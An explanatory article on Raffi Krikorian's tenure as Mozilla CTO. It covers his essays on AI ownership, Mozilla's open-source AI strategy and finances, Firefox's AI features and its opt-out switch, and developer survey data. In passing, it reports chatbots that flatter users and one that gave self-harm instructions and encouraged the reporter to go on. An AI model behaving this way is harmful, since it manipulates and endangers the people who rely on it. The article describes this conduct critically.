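# Raffi Krikorian at Mozilla: open-source AI and Mozilla's AI strategy

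## Krikorian's appointment and the organisation he joined

Raffi Krikorian is a technology executive and writer who became chief technology officer (CTO) of Mozilla in September 2025. Mozilla is the group of organisations behind the Firefox web browser and the Thunderbird e-mail program. The non-profit Mozilla Foundation owns and controls the group's companies. Krikorian leads Mozilla's work on open-source artificial intelligence, roughly, AI that people can download, run and change themselves. Since taking the post, he has argued that people should own the AI they depend on instead of renting it. He also argues that open models trail closed ones mainly in ease of use, and that safety rules for the models themselves are misdirected.

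Mozilla (2025) announced Krikorian's appointment on its blog on 22 September and issued a press release on 29 September (Mozilla, 2025). He is the first CTO for the whole "portfolio", Mozilla's word for its family of organisations, and he reports to Mozilla's president, Mark Surman. His brief is to develop "trustworthy and open source AI". In the announcement, Krikorian said that criticising how companies build AI was no longer enough, that people needed "real, working alternatives", and that few places besides Mozilla could supply them. In his post *I'm Joining Mozilla as CTO*, he described the move as a way back to the roots of technology as a public good.

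Before his appointment, Krikorian had sat on the Foundation's board since 2023 and on the board of Mozilla.ai, the group's AI tools company, since 2024. Mozilla named him chair of Mozilla.ai while he still worked elsewhere. He was therefore a director, but not yet an executive, when Mozilla wrote the strategy he now carries out.

Two of Krikorian's earlier jobs are directly relevant to his writing. He was vice president of platform engineering at Twitter, where he ran the infrastructure behind the service, and he later directed Uber's Advanced Technologies Center, which put the first passenger-carrying fleet of self-driving cars on the road. He then became the first CTO of the Democratic National Committee, where he handled data and digital security for the party's candidates. After that he was CTO of Emerson Collective, a philanthropic and investment organisation, where he tried to bring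 technologists into fields such as education and immigration.

### What "open" means here

If a self-employed plumber uses a closed model to help with customer e-mail, her messages go to the model owner's service, which sends back answers. The owner can raise the price, change the model overnight or end the service.

A model with open weights gives the plumber another choice. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers. Once a developer publishes them, she can run the model on her own computer, or pay a hosting firm to run it, and keep that version for as long as she likes. She may still not know what the developer trained it on. With open-source AI in the strict sense, the developer also supplies what other people need to study, change and share the system, including information about the training data. Ayah Bdeir's *Shaping AI we can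 trust*, an account of Mozilla's AI plans from before Krikorian's appointment, credits the Open Source Initiative, a standards body for open software, with the industry's first definition of open-source AI. Krikorian often says "open source" where "open weights" would be more exact.

So far the plumber's model only writes text. An agent can also act, such as by sending the reply and moving the appointment in her calendar. To do this, the model needs software called a harness, which controls what folders it can read, what it remembers about a customer from last month, and whether it has to ask before it sends anything. She could run a free open-weights model inside another company's harness, and that company might then hold her customer history and passwords. Krikorian now thinks the real contest is over "who owns the harness, the memory, and the keys".

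### Two essays in The Atlantic

The ownership argument appeared in *The Validation Machines*, published in The Atlantic in October 2025, soon after he started. Krikorian argues there that chatbots agree with people too readily. They win trust by soothing and flattering people, and he thinks trust steers a person's choices more effectively than any limit on what the person can see. Users also have no say in whose values shape the answers. Each answer reflects the values of the people who built the system and their incentives to keep users engaged, save on computing, promote in-house products and avoid controversy.

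He then turns to politics, arguing that people develop judgement by pausing before they believe something and by disagreeing with others. He cites James Madison on the place of faction in a free society. In his view, software that removes all such friction leaves citizens out of practice at exercising judgement.

His remedies include letting independent researchers audit large platforms and adding labels that tell users about sources and commercial partnerships, much as food labels list ingredients. He wants schools to teach children who profits from AI, and he wants people to own their systems, or at least have systems that a community can inspect and improve. He borrows from Ethan Zuckerman of the University of Massachusetts at Amherst the idea of a "digital fiduciary", an AI that clearly works for its user. He also points to France's support for Mistral's open models and to open AI infrastructure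 for public education in India.

The conclusions go further than the evidence supports. The evidence comes mostly from other journalists' reporting on a chatbot that gave instructions for self-harm and encouraged the reporter to go on, a man who lost his job over a ten-hour-a-day habit, and a student shaken by how closely a machine seemed to attend to her. These cases show that flattery can do serious harm, but not how often it does, and they provide little evidence about democracy. The link between flattery and ownership is also weak. A downloaded copy of a model trained to please will please its new owner just as much. Open weights do let people outside the company examine and retrain the model, but most users will never do this themselves.

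In *My Self-Driving Car Crash*, Krikorian (2026) describes a crash that happened while he was supervising Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in his own car. The car was making a turn when the steering wheel jerked one way and then the other and the car slowed unexpectedly. He took over, and the car hit a wall. He says he does not know exactly what the system was doing. Full Self-Driving is a "Level 2" system, which automates part of the driving but requires a human to watch it constantly.

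Electrek, a news site that covers electric cars, highlighted his explanation of why this kind of supervision fails. A machine that nearly always works is dangerous because people trust it just enough to stop paying attention, whereas an unreliable one keeps the driver alert and a perfect one needs no driver. Psychologists call this loss of attention the vigilance decrement. According to the summary at jmason.ie (2026), a technology blog, drivers need five to eight seconds to re-engage after the car hands back control, which is longer than an emergency allows.

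Krikorian also complains that Tesla's logs often help to place legal responsibility on the driver, while drivers who ask for their own data say they receive fragments. In a wrongful-death case in Florida, the plaintiffs hired a hacker to recover evidence from the car's computer chip after Tesla said it could not find the data. The jury found Tesla partly liable and awarded $243 million. In a passage quoted on Readwise, Krikorian says the same supervision problem arises with inboxes, search results and medical charts, where software still makes mistakes that a person has to catch.

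The argument rests on research about attention and doesn't depend on the crash. One driver's account of one crash is weak evidence about how safe Full Self-Driving is, and Krikorian himself reports Tesla's figure of millions of miles between serious incidents. The argument also applies quite well to agents. A plumber who has approved two hundred good replies from her agent will probably approve the next one without reading it, so a button that asks her permission is less of a safeguard than it looks. Owning the agent would not make her more attentive, but it could give her the logs when something went wrong. A Tesla driver can struggle to get the logs from a car he has paid for, so on access to logs the second essay supports the case for ownership better than the first does.

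### Who decides what at Mozilla

Krikorian is Chief Technology Officer of Mozilla.org, the umbrella function inside the Mozilla Foundation. According to Mozilla's *Summary Portfolio Strategy* (2025), Mozilla.org draws up a rolling three-year strategy, allocates capital to Mozilla's organisations on the basis of their annual plans, and coordinates branding and public policy. Other parts of Mozilla are responsible for the products.

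Mozilla Corporation makes Firefox. MZLA Technologies, under Ryan Sipes, makes Thunderbird and depends largely on users' donations and volunteer code. Mozilla.ai builds open-source AI tools for developers and businesses. Mozilla Ventures invests in start-ups and has stakes in more than 50 companies. The Foundation owns the Mozilla companies and runs charitable programmes, including Common Voice, a public collection of recorded speech for training AI. Search revenue supports much of the group, and Mozilla says its companies pay royalties to the Foundation.

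Firefox has its own management. When Krikorian arrived, its general manager was Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, who has since become chief executive of the Corporation. Ajit Varma is now Head of Firefox. Bobby Holley has been Firefox's CTO since 2023, and Mozilla describes him as the "final decider for technical concerns" there. AI features in Firefox are therefore primarily these people's decision. Krikorian can influence them through group strategy, but crediting or blaming him for a feature would require more evidence.

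He is closer to Mozilla.ai, where he still sits on the board with Surman. The company's stated aim of building "tools you can own, not rent" is nearly word for word his own slogan. Mozilla.ai hired the AI researcher John Dickerson as chief executive in 2025, but Mozilla's website lists only a chief of staff and a vice president of engineering on the company's leadership team.

Mozilla's *What we're building* describes Krikorian's task as helping "the equivalent of a LAMP stack for AI" to emerge. LAMP stands for Linux, Apache, MySQL and PHP, four free programs that together let almost anyone run a website. Bdeir had already made the comparison at Mozilla before Krikorian became CTO, writing of a "Local AI LAMP stack" and of open models almost level with the best closed ones. Krikorian's January 2026 essay on strategy builds on both ideas.

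### The strategy and the money behind it

Surman set out the larger plan in *Rewiring Mozilla*, which Mozilla published in November 2025. It starts from the browser wars, when Microsoft's Internet Explorer had 95 per cent of the market. By Surman's account, Firefox cut that to 55 per cent in a few years while spreading open standards. Mozilla now wants to do the same for AI, as one member of what Surman calls a "rebel alliance" of companies, developers and communities. The work covers open-source AI for developers, public-interest AI for communities that the market neglects, and trustworthy AI products for everyone.

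The precedent is encouraging, but Mozilla acknowledges in its own strategy document that each additional AI user adds a significant cost, whereas another copy of a browser costs its maker almost nothing. This makes it harder to win in AI by giving away a good product.

Mozilla says it will judge itself by a "double bottom line" of mission and money. The June 2025 strategy document gives the measures and starting points. The Manifesto in the first two rows is Mozilla's statement of principles for the internet, including privacy, openness and individual control.

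| Measure | Starting point | Goal for 2026–2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating organisations with a flagship AI product that advances the Manifesto | 40% | 100% |
| Products and programmes that openly document how they advance the Manifesto | 0% | All |
| Revenue from sources other than search | About $90 million in 2025 | 20% growth a year |
| Organisations with more than $25 million a year in outside revenue | 1 | At least 3 |
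| Royalties and dividends to Mozilla.org | $24 million in 2025 | 10% growth a year |

The financial targets are easy to check, but the mission targets are less so because Mozilla itself decides whether a product advances its Manifesto. The first mission target has also changed. In the later *Investing in a rebel alliance*, Mozilla aims for every product to offer useful, trustworthy AI or "no AI at all". A Firefox with its AI switched off counts as a success under that wording, but would not clearly have counted under the November version.

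Mozilla reports about $1.4 billion in reserves and no debt. It expects to spend about $650 million in 2026, so the reserves would cover roughly two years. Around 80 per cent of the 2026 spending goes to core products such as Firefox and Thunderbird, and around 20 per cent, or some $130 million, goes to trustworthy, open-source AI. The AI share covers AI features, start-up investments, developer tools, grants and fellowships. eWeek's *Mozilla’s $1.4B AI Rebel Alliance Strategy* reported a plan to deploy the whole reserve in support of mission-driven AI projects, which is far more than the budget allots to AI.

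Most of Mozilla's income comes from search, mainly from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. The strategy document gives search's share of revenue as about 85 per cent in one place and 80 per cent in another. Firefox-related income was $658.5 million in 2024. If Mozilla meets its growth target every year, revenue from other sources will reach about $155 million in 2028, less than a quarter of Firefox-related income in 2024. Mozilla would then be less dependent on Google, but not independent of it.

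The exposure has two causes, a legal case against Google and the rise of AI. According to TechCentral.ie, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in search and search text advertising, in a case that covered its default deals with browsers including Firefox. In September 2025 he imposed restrictions on Google for six years. The case is now before an appeals court, where Mozilla has filed a brief warning that users could lose a browser that takes privacy seriously. Mozilla's planners also write that search is "collapsing" as people ask chatbots their questions, and they expect search advertising to fall sharply as a result. That gives Mozilla a commercial reason to get into AI, in addition to the reason in its Manifesto.

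The same planners list a threat that bears on Krikorian's job in particular. Mozilla plans to supply tools that make open models easy to use, but it relies largely on others to release the models. If the big technology companies and the Chinese developers stop releasing them, and no public body takes their place, the planners judge that Mozilla's strategy would be "obsolete / outflanked".

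## AI features in Firefox and how users reacted

By autumn 2025, Firefox had several features that Mozilla classes as AI, most of which ran on the user's device. Firefox downloads small models to translate web pages, list a page's key points before the user opens a link, and suggest alt text (a written description of an image) when someone adds a picture to a PDF. Firefox also helps group tabs. When the user right-clicks a tab group and asks for more tabs, it suggests open ones with similar titles and descriptions. According to Digital Watch's *Smart tab management comes to Firefox with local AI*, this process also runs entirely on the device.

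Two other features can send text off the user's device. The chatbot sidebar opens a service such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini next to the web page, and whatever the user types goes to the company that runs the service. Shake to Summarize, on the iPhone, summarizes a page when the user shakes the phone. According to eWeek's *Firefox 155 Expands AI, but Enterprise Controls Still Have Mobile Gaps* (2026), an iPhone 15 Pro or later with up-to-date software uses Apple's own AI to do this, while other supported phones use a Mistral model hosted by Mozilla.

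### AI Window and the "modern AI browser"

On 13 November 2025 Mozilla announced AI Window, a third type of Firefox window alongside the ordinary and private ones, with a built-in AI assistant. Ajit Varma, who then led Firefox's product team, promised that users would never have AI "forced into" their browsing experience. They would also choose which model powered the assistant, whereas Microsoft builds its own Copilot into Edge and Google promotes Gemini in Chrome. Mozilla needed a way to set Firefox apart from its larger rivals. eWeek's *Mozilla Unveils Opt-In ‘AI Window’ for Firefox Amid User Pushback* (2025) put Firefox's share of desktop browsing at about 3.86 per cent, against roughly 78 per cent for Chrome.

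In *Building AI the Firefox way*, Mozilla product manager Jolie Huang asked for comments on the company's forum. She acknowledged that many people would prefer no AI in their browser and said that settings to control it were coming. She also argued that "standing still while technology moves forward" would not help the web or its users. The post drew 966 replies, overwhelmingly hostile. eWeek quoted an early one: "You are moving me away from Firefox."

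The anger grew a month later. On 16 December Mozilla (2025) named Anthony Enzor-DeMeo chief executive of Mozilla Corporation. He angered people by saying that Firefox would become a "modern AI browser", though he also said that AI should always be a choice that people could easily turn off. Many of the fiercest replies under Huang's post complain about the new chief executive, so they date from mid-December or later and are not reactions to the November announcement alone.

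Several of these users had switched to Firefox specifically to get away from AI in Chrome, one of them only the month before. One had used Firefox since 2008 and had never felt the need to comment on Mozilla's decisions. Another opened an account just to object. The thread is useful evidence of why these users objected, but it can't show how many others agreed, because people who go out of their way to object aren't representative of Firefox's users.

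Eight months later, in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*, Enzor-DeMeo (2026) called the backlash "a gut punch" and wrote that he had deserved it. He had told interviewers that the AI features were optional, and "AI" was the last word he expected to cause trouble. By his account, the reaction led Mozilla to speed up work on a switch to turn off all the AI features. He adds that he was also tired of seeing AI pop up everywhere.

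### The switch

Thurrott's *Firefox 148 Arrives with AI Kill Switch* reported the release of the switch that Enzor-DeMeo had promised in December. According to Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox*, version 148 began rolling out on 24 February 2026 with a new "AI controls" page in its desktop settings. At launch, the page covered translation, alt text in PDFs, tab grouping, link previews and the chatbot sidebar. Mozilla has since added Smart Window, the successor to AI Window.

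A master switch, "Block AI enhancements", hides all of these features and stops Firefox from advertising them. It also applies to AI features Mozilla adds later, and Firefox keeps the user's choice after updates. Someone who wants only translation can block everything and then turn translation back on. Each feature has three settings. "Available" lets the user see and try the feature, "Enabled" means the user has opted in, and "Blocked" hides the feature and deletes any model Firefox has downloaded for it.

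Firefox's AI block does not cover older machine learning, such as systems that rank or classify things, which Firefox has used for years, according to Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls*. Websites and search engines can still show AI to users, and browser extensions can still call outside AI services. Companies can enforce the settings on desktop computers, but eWeek found no documented way for them to do so on phones. Techlore, a privacy outlet, still judged the opt-out real and easy to find.

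Enzor-DeMeo said, "Almost nobody used it." In the months after the launch, about 1 per cent of users turned AI off completely and 3 per cent turned off particular features, more often those that resemble generative AI.

The meaning of those figures depends on Firefox's default settings, and reports about these conflict. The switch that blocks AI features is probably off by default, so users see the features until they turn it on. Mozilla instructs people who want no AI to turn on the block, and a count of people who turned AI off would make little sense if it had been off from the start. Privacy Guides' *Firefox 148 Releases with Promised AI Killswitch Feature* (2026) stated that Firefox blocks its AI features until the user opts in, and heise online's *Firefox 148 brings central AI control and new web standards* also described the block as on by default, but both are probably mistaken. Mozilla's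 help page does not give the default setting for each feature.

If so, the 1 per cent figure shows that few people changed the settings, which is true of most settings in most software. It is weak evidence of how many people like the features. It also leaves out anyone who had already moved to another browser, and it may undercount the most privacy-minded users, who are the most likely to stop Firefox from reporting how they use it. For every 100 million users, 1 per cent is a million people, far more than ever posted on the forum. Still, the figure counts against the many posters who claimed that no Firefox user wants AI. If most users had felt as strongly as those posters did, many more would have used the switch.

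Enzor-DeMeo warns against taking the result as a sign that users like AI. His essay gives no figures for how many people actively use the features, which would be a better measure of demand. The market-share figure from November 2025 is also inconclusive, because it predates most of the threats to leave.

### Smart Window

Mozilla released AI Window under the name Smart Window. It began offering the feature gradually in the United States and Canada with Firefox 150, according to Mozilla's *Is Smart Window safe and private*, and the feature was still a beta, or test version, in September 2026. Users must opt in and have a Mozilla account.

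Suppose the self-employed plumber asks Smart Window to compare the boilers she looked at last week. A small model on her computer first classifies her question as one for the assistant or for a search engine. If it is for the assistant, Smart Window searches the titles and addresses in her browsing history, opens likely matches in the background and adds what it finds to her question. It sends all of this to a Mozilla server, which passes it on to the company running the assistant's model. That company sees Mozilla's network address instead of hers. If the model needs current information from the web, Mozilla sends a query to Exa, an AI search company.

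Smart Window also saves guesses about the user's interests, which Mozilla calls Memories. Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice* gives the example of someone who searches for vegan restaurants and asks whether Oreos are vegan, from which the assistant may infer an interest in veganism. Smart Window can also draw on browsing in ordinary Firefox windows, but never in private ones. By default, a Mozilla server makes the inferences and then discards the data. The Memories stay on the user's device and expire unless later activity renews them. Each answer lists the Memories used to produce it, and the user can delete any of them or ask again without them.

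Smart Window is opt-in, but its memory was on by default when It's FOSS, a site about open-source software, tried it in May 2026. The boxes that let it learn from chats and from browsing across Firefox were already ticked at setup, so a user who clicked through to get help with one task also let Firefox profile the rest of their browsing.

Two of the first three models offered in Smart Window have open weights. Mozilla's *Model choices in Smart Window* lists these as Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, for general use, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, for more personal answers. The third is Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for speed. The setup screen led with labels such as "Fast" and "Flexible", and the It's FOSS reviewer picked OpenAI's model without noticing who had made it. Users can also connect their own model, including one on their computer, and their requests then bypass Mozilla's server.

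Krikorian judges AI by who owns "the harness, the memory, and the keys". By that test, Smart Window does better than most assistants but falls short of user ownership. Its memory is stored on the user's device, and users can change the model. But the standard models depend on Mozilla's server and have a daily usage limit, and Mozilla can withdraw any model it offers. For now, ownership in Krikorian's sense is an option for enthusiasts who connect their own model, which removes much of the dependence on Mozilla, although Mozilla warns that Smart Window may then not work as expected.

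The harness will matter more as the assistant takes on more tasks. The assistant can already close and organise tabs on request. Mozilla's October 2026 roadmap, *See what's next for Firefox*, includes filling in online forms and watching a page for changes. Varma has also said Mozilla is testing ways for the AI to change browser settings and write small extensions. These features would make Smart Window an agent, and a mistake could then put the wrong address on an order rather than produce a poor summary.

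### The Mistral partnership

On 16 September 2026 Mozilla and the French AI company Mistral announced that they would add the model Mistral Small 4 to Smart Window. As part of the partnership, the beta also expanded to France, its first new market, with official support for French. Mozilla says it chose the model after testing it, partly for its performance in several languages. Mistral expected the beta to reach Britain and Germany later in the year. It also said that partners like itself agree not to retain users' data.

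Mistral announced that Smart Window is "now powered by Mistral models", while Mozilla stresses that users can still choose from many others. Belfiore (2026), in *Firefox lance son assistant IA en français, une première en Europe*, reported that Mistral's model is the recommended option in the United States and Canada. The recommendation matters a good deal because so few people change their settings. Google pays to be the default search engine for the same reason.

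Mozilla calls the model "open-source", while Mistral refers to "open weight" models, which is the more exact term. The deal brings open weights to people who would never download a model themselves, and this is the practical gap that Krikorian wants Mozilla to fill. These people use the model through a service that Mozilla runs and don't own it, much as with a closed model, but the privacy terms are better and leaving is easier.

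Smart Window does not yet bring in money. Fast Company Middle East's *Mozilla is bringing AI to Firefox* reported in August 2026 that Mozilla pays Exa for its part in the feature. Varma said it was too early to decide how Smart Window might earn revenue. He also said that searches per person had gone up since generative AI arrived, whereas Mozilla's planners had written a year earlier that search was "collapsing". If Varma is right, the commercial case for hurrying AI into Firefox is weaker than the strategy document suggests.

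### The objections and Mozilla's replies

Mozilla has better answers to some of the forum users' objections than to others. One user wrote in capitals that there is no privacy or security with AI. This is wrong as a general claim, because a translation model that runs on a laptop does not need to send the page anywhere. The objection is stronger for Smart Window, which sends browsing data to a Mozilla server by default. Mozilla replies that it keeps no chat logs without permission and does not train models on what people do in Smart Window. These are serious commitments, but users have to trust Mozilla to keep them, and many of the posters said they had lost trust in the company.

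Others complained of bloat. They expected AI to slow the browser down, and they wanted Mozilla's developers to work on speed and security. Blocking a feature deletes its model, which partly addresses the concern about speed. Varma told Fast Company that Mozilla was still making improvements unrelated to AI, such as better bookmark search and video playback in the latest version. But developers still spend time on the AI features, even if a user turns them off. One poster suggested releasing each feature as an add-on, so that downloads would show how many people wanted it and Mozilla could quietly drop it if few did. Downloads would have measured demand much better than the opt-out figures.

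A third group disputed what "optional" means. One user asked why Mozilla didn't leave AI off by default. Another predicted that Mozilla would in time treat users' silence as agreement and switch everything on. The master switch addresses this fear for anyone who uses it, since it covers future features and survives updates. Varma also said of people who turn off Smart Window, "We won't actually upsell a user to ever use it again." Neither protects people who never open the settings, who appear to be nearly all users.

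The last objection is to generative AI itself. Posters said it relied on stolen creative work, used up water in places already short of it and produced false information. In their view, a switch to turn AI off doesn't resolve these ethical objections, because Mozilla would still be paying for the technology and helping to make it normal. Hidde de Vries, a former Mozilla employee who uses a version of Firefox without AI, found the features "fairly sensible" and wrote that the issue was neither the features nor the switch. Mozilla replies that the web is changing anyway and that not taking part helps no one. Its *Choose the level of AI integration in your browser with Firefox*, published in September 2026, treats the use of AI as a matter of personal preference, a view these critics reject.

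The technology writer Anil Dash has made a stronger case for Mozilla's position. He argues that many people already want and use AI, so they need a safer version of it, which Firefox could supply. Enzor-DeMeo cites Pew Research Center survey figures that support this premise. About half of American adults now use AI chatbots, up from a third two years earlier, but 59 per cent are not confident that American companies will develop and use AI responsibly.

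It is less certain that they want it from a browser. OpenAI launched an AI browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in 2025 but has since discontinued it and moved its web features into ChatGPT. Varma says such browsers have not taken off partly because browsers are hard to build, which would favour Mozilla. One of the forum's calmer critics doubted the plan because people who are happy with AI in Chrome have no need to switch, while people who took the trouble to install Firefox often did so because it was different. If that is right, Mozilla could lose some of its current users without gaining many new ones.

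## The 2026 plan for open-source AI and the evidence for it

### The January essay

Krikorian published his plan in January 2026 as Mozilla's *Owners, not renters*. Like Surman in *Rewiring Mozilla*, he starts with Firefox's success against Internet Explorer, but he uses it to make a point about software's loyalty to its users. Engineers call a browser a "user agent" because it acts for the person using it, for example by blocking ads that a website wants to show. AI systems are now taking over the browser's place between people and the internet. Engineers traditionally divide a network into seven layers, so Krikorian calls these systems "Layer 8". He asks whose interests they will serve if people only rent them.

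Krikorian concedes that closed systems are winning because they are easier to use. A developer can send one request to a company such as OpenAI and have a prototype in minutes, because the company supplies the model, chips, hosting, safety filters and billing together. With open models, the developer has to find these parts in dozens of separate projects and make them work together. Krikorian admits that he uses closed systems himself on late-night projects. He told Turing Post early in 2026 that he could not honestly advise companies to experiment with open-source AI. Mozilla's own AI teams still relied heavily on OpenAI and on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

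Krikorian concludes that developers choose closed models because of "a developer experience problem", not a lack of principles, and that better software can solve it. He points out that open personal computers and the open web were once clumsy too, and that they won by letting more people experiment. However, although any manufacturer could build a PC, most PCs ran Microsoft's closed operating system. Turing Post's interviewer also reminded him that Chrome later pushed Firefox down to about 5 per cent of the market. He replied that Mozilla had still won what mattered, since Google had to release an open-source browser and keep to common standards. Signal, the encrypted messaging app, likewise pushed larger rivals towards encryption without replacing them. By this standard, which is much lower than ownership for everyone, Mozilla could succeed in AI even if most people kept renting it, provided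 that the closed companies gave them better terms.

The essay lists four areas where a push could still change what becomes normal: developer experience, data, models and compute. Developers would choose open tools if these worked as well as closed ones. Communities increasingly want AI companies to get consent and pay for data they used to take from the web for free. Groups that could never afford to build the largest models can build small and specialised ones. Compute, meaning access to the chips that run AI, is the "choke point", and Krikorian hopes nationally controlled clouds, shared hardware and idle chips will ease it.

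His proposed stack has a layer for each area. From top to bottom, the layers are developer tools, data standards that record where data came from and who agreed to its use, interchangeable models, and computing power spread among many owners. Mozilla expects to work on the developer tools and perhaps the data layer. It would leave models and computing power, the two most expensive layers, to others, because it can't afford to compete on models and Krikorian thinks computing power will be the hardest layer to change.

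### Harnesses, memory and sovereignty

Krikorian has since emphasized the harness more. This is software that breaks a job into steps, calls the model repeatedly and runs other programs in between. In an interview in *Why the AI Policy Debate Should Focus More on the Harness and Protocol Layers* (Hendrix, 2026), he said that adding a harness makes the same model about 10 to 20 per cent better at coding. He sees an opening there because a small company can write a harness for far less than it costs to train a model.

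That opening for independent harnesses may not last. *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (Shrivastava, 2026) describes an independent harness that beat an AI lab's own by almost 22 percentage points on a coding test. Within two months, the lab had adapted its harness to its latest model and overtaken the best independent one. Only a company that makes both the model and the harness can fit each to the other. This matters to Mozilla because it plans to build its own harness as a source of revenue, according to Open Source For You.

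Krikorian also expects companies to use memory to hold on to users. He told Artifacts' *Open it up* that someone who uses ChatGPT for a week and then moves to Claude is "talking to an amnesiac". The self-employed plumber could change her agent's model in an afternoon, but she might lose everything it had learned about which customers pay late and who has an old boiler. Krikorian wants her to keep that memory herself and let any model use it. In CXOTalk's interview *Mozilla CTO*, he cited a survey by Zapier, a workplace automation company, in which about 85 per cent of businesses thought they could switch AI provider but only about 30 per cent managed it when they tried. Tim O'Reilly, the technology publisher, points to others already working on the problem, including Letta and Nous Research for portable memory, and Goose and Pi for open harnesses.

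Krikorian makes a similar argument about countries. In June 2026 a US export-control order cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for about 20 days, and customers could do nothing about it. A model on their own servers would have kept running. Mozilla's *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty* (2025) had already urged European governments to back open-source AI, partly so they could audit it and adapt it to their own languages. Surman (2026) wants a coalition of "middle powers" to build an alternative to Silicon Valley and China's AI labs.

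Most of the popular open models currently come from China. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. Krikorian calls this a concentration risk, and says the same of American dominance in closed models. A Chinese company can't cut off a government that has already downloaded its weights, but it can stop publishing new ones, and the government's copy would then be out of date within months.

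### The tools and the missing stack

Mozilla.ai has built much of the developer layer. Its any-llm library gives a program a single way to call many models, so a developer can move from OpenAI to a model on a laptop by changing one setting. Otari, which grew out of any-llm, sits between a company's software and the models. It sends each request to a suitable model, tracks spending and enforces budgets. A company can run it on its own servers. The any-guardrail library gives a program a single way to use many guardrails, which check a model's inputs and outputs for harmful or unwanted content.

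Octonous is an agent for office work. A user describes a task, and Octonous carries it out across e-mail, documents and other connected apps, on a schedule if the user wants. According to Mozilla.ai's home page, *We're building a future where AI works for you*, the user reviews and approves each action before it runs. Krikorian's point about inattentive Tesla drivers also applies to these approvals. He told CXOTalk that people would come to treat constant requests for permission like cookie banners, and Mozilla reports that users approve agents' requests up to 93 per cent of the time. He would prefer software that interrupts the user only when an agent does something unusual, or that can undo the agent's mistakes. The home page doesn't advertise either feature for Octonous.

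Two other projects come from elsewhere in the group. The Mozilla Data Collective is a marketplace where communities and institutions can license their data to AI developers on their own terms, and Mozilla takes a small fee. Early in 2026 the collective was talking to radio stations around the world about recordings with transcripts. Thunderbolt, from the Thunderbird team, is a chat program for companies. It searches internal documents for passages relevant to an employee's question and gives them to a model on the company's own servers, so the documents don't have to leave the company.

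Krikorian most wants a single package that installs a complete open stack with one command and lets a company replace any part later. He compares it to Ubuntu, which made Linux manageable by choosing a sensible set of programs for people. He and his colleagues had catalogued open projects for almost every layer, but few were ready for business use. In mid-2026 he said the package was "not done yet." In October Mozilla.ai's home page still listed only separate tools, with no figures for how many people used them. Until Mozilla publishes such figures, there is little evidence that its tools have made open models easier for many developers to use.

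Mozilla also has a competitor, or perhaps a partner, in Current AI, a public-private partnership that is planning a complete AI product made entirely from open components. According to O'Reilly, Current AI has roughly $400 million in backing so far, about three times what Mozilla expects to spend on AI in 2026.

### What developers reported

The best test of Krikorian's diagnosis is Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), first published in July and updated in September. The research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers for it in May (Carey, 2026, *Mozilla Report*). Many of the results are based on about 1,410 of them, and some of the results on production use are based on 954 professional developers.

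Of the developers counted, 79 per cent use open models and 71 per cent use closed ones. Half use both, 29 per cent use only open models and 21 per cent use only closed ones. These three groups add up to 100 per cent, so the count seems to leave out developers who use no AI models.

Among developers who use open models, 51 per cent have put one into production, compared with 63 per cent for closed models. Mozilla attributes the gap to tooling. Krikorian told Artifacts that 70 per cent of developers had tried open-source AI and only 30 per cent of those had reached production, or about 21 per cent overall. The published figures imply about 40 per cent overall.

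Company size complicates the tooling explanation. In companies with 2 to 50 employees, open models reach production 53 per cent of the time and closed models 54 per cent. In companies with more than 1,000 employees, the figures are 57 and 73 per cent. If awkward software were the main obstacle, the gap should be widest in small companies, which have the fewest specialists to deal with it. A likelier explanation is that large companies buy support contracts and security certifications along with a closed model, and nobody sells them an equally complete package for an open one. Mozilla could write excellent free software without providing that support and certification.

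Developers also named the problems they had with open models:

| Problem | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| High infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Model performance not good enough | 17% |
| No major challenges | 12% |

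Performance ranks low on the list, as Krikorian would expect, but better tools would only partly help with the top two problems. A comparison of developers who gave up on open models with those who still use them supports his position better. Both groups complained about cost and compliance about equally, but those who left were more likely to mention day-to-day operation. On this evidence, he is right that poor usability drives people away, though it is only one of several obstacles to the use of open models.

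### How far behind open models are

Krikorian wrote in January that the capability gap between open and closed models was closing fast. According to Shrivastava's account of the July report, closed models led by about 8 percentage points in January 2024 and by almost nothing in February 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. The lead then grew to 3.3 points. The gap is therefore much smaller than in 2024, but it had widened in the year before Krikorian wrote.

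The average also hides large differences between tasks. Kimi K3, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked first at building web pages and came within half a point of a closed rival on command-line tasks. On professional knowledge work, it was 92 Elo points behind Fable 5, so graders would prefer Fable's work about 63 per cent of the time. When models had to find several facts in a text of a million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41 per cent. A friendlier interface won't fix that gap in ability for someone searching a long case file.

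Mozilla also expresses the gap as a delay. It uses data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can handle, based on how long they would take a skilled person. A model's "50% horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Mozilla estimates that open models reach a given horizon 4.4 months after closed ones, and that the closed horizon doubles every 5.5 months. The best closed model is therefore 0.8 of a doubling ahead (4.4/5.5), so its horizon is about 1.74 times as long (2^0.8). If its horizon is 12 hours, the best open model's is about 7. Mozilla says either kind of model "does the job" on tasks under eight hours. That is too generous, because a model fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon.

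If open models' horizon doubles every 3.9 months, as Mozilla estimates, and closed models' every 5.5 months, open models gain 1/3.9 − 1/5.5 ≈ 0.075 of a doubling each month and would catch up in about 11 months. If the open models' figure were 5 months, catching up would take nearly four years, and at 5.5 months it would never happen. A few unusually good or bad releases could shift the estimate that much. The projection also holds only if open developers keep up their pace once they have no closed leader to learn from.

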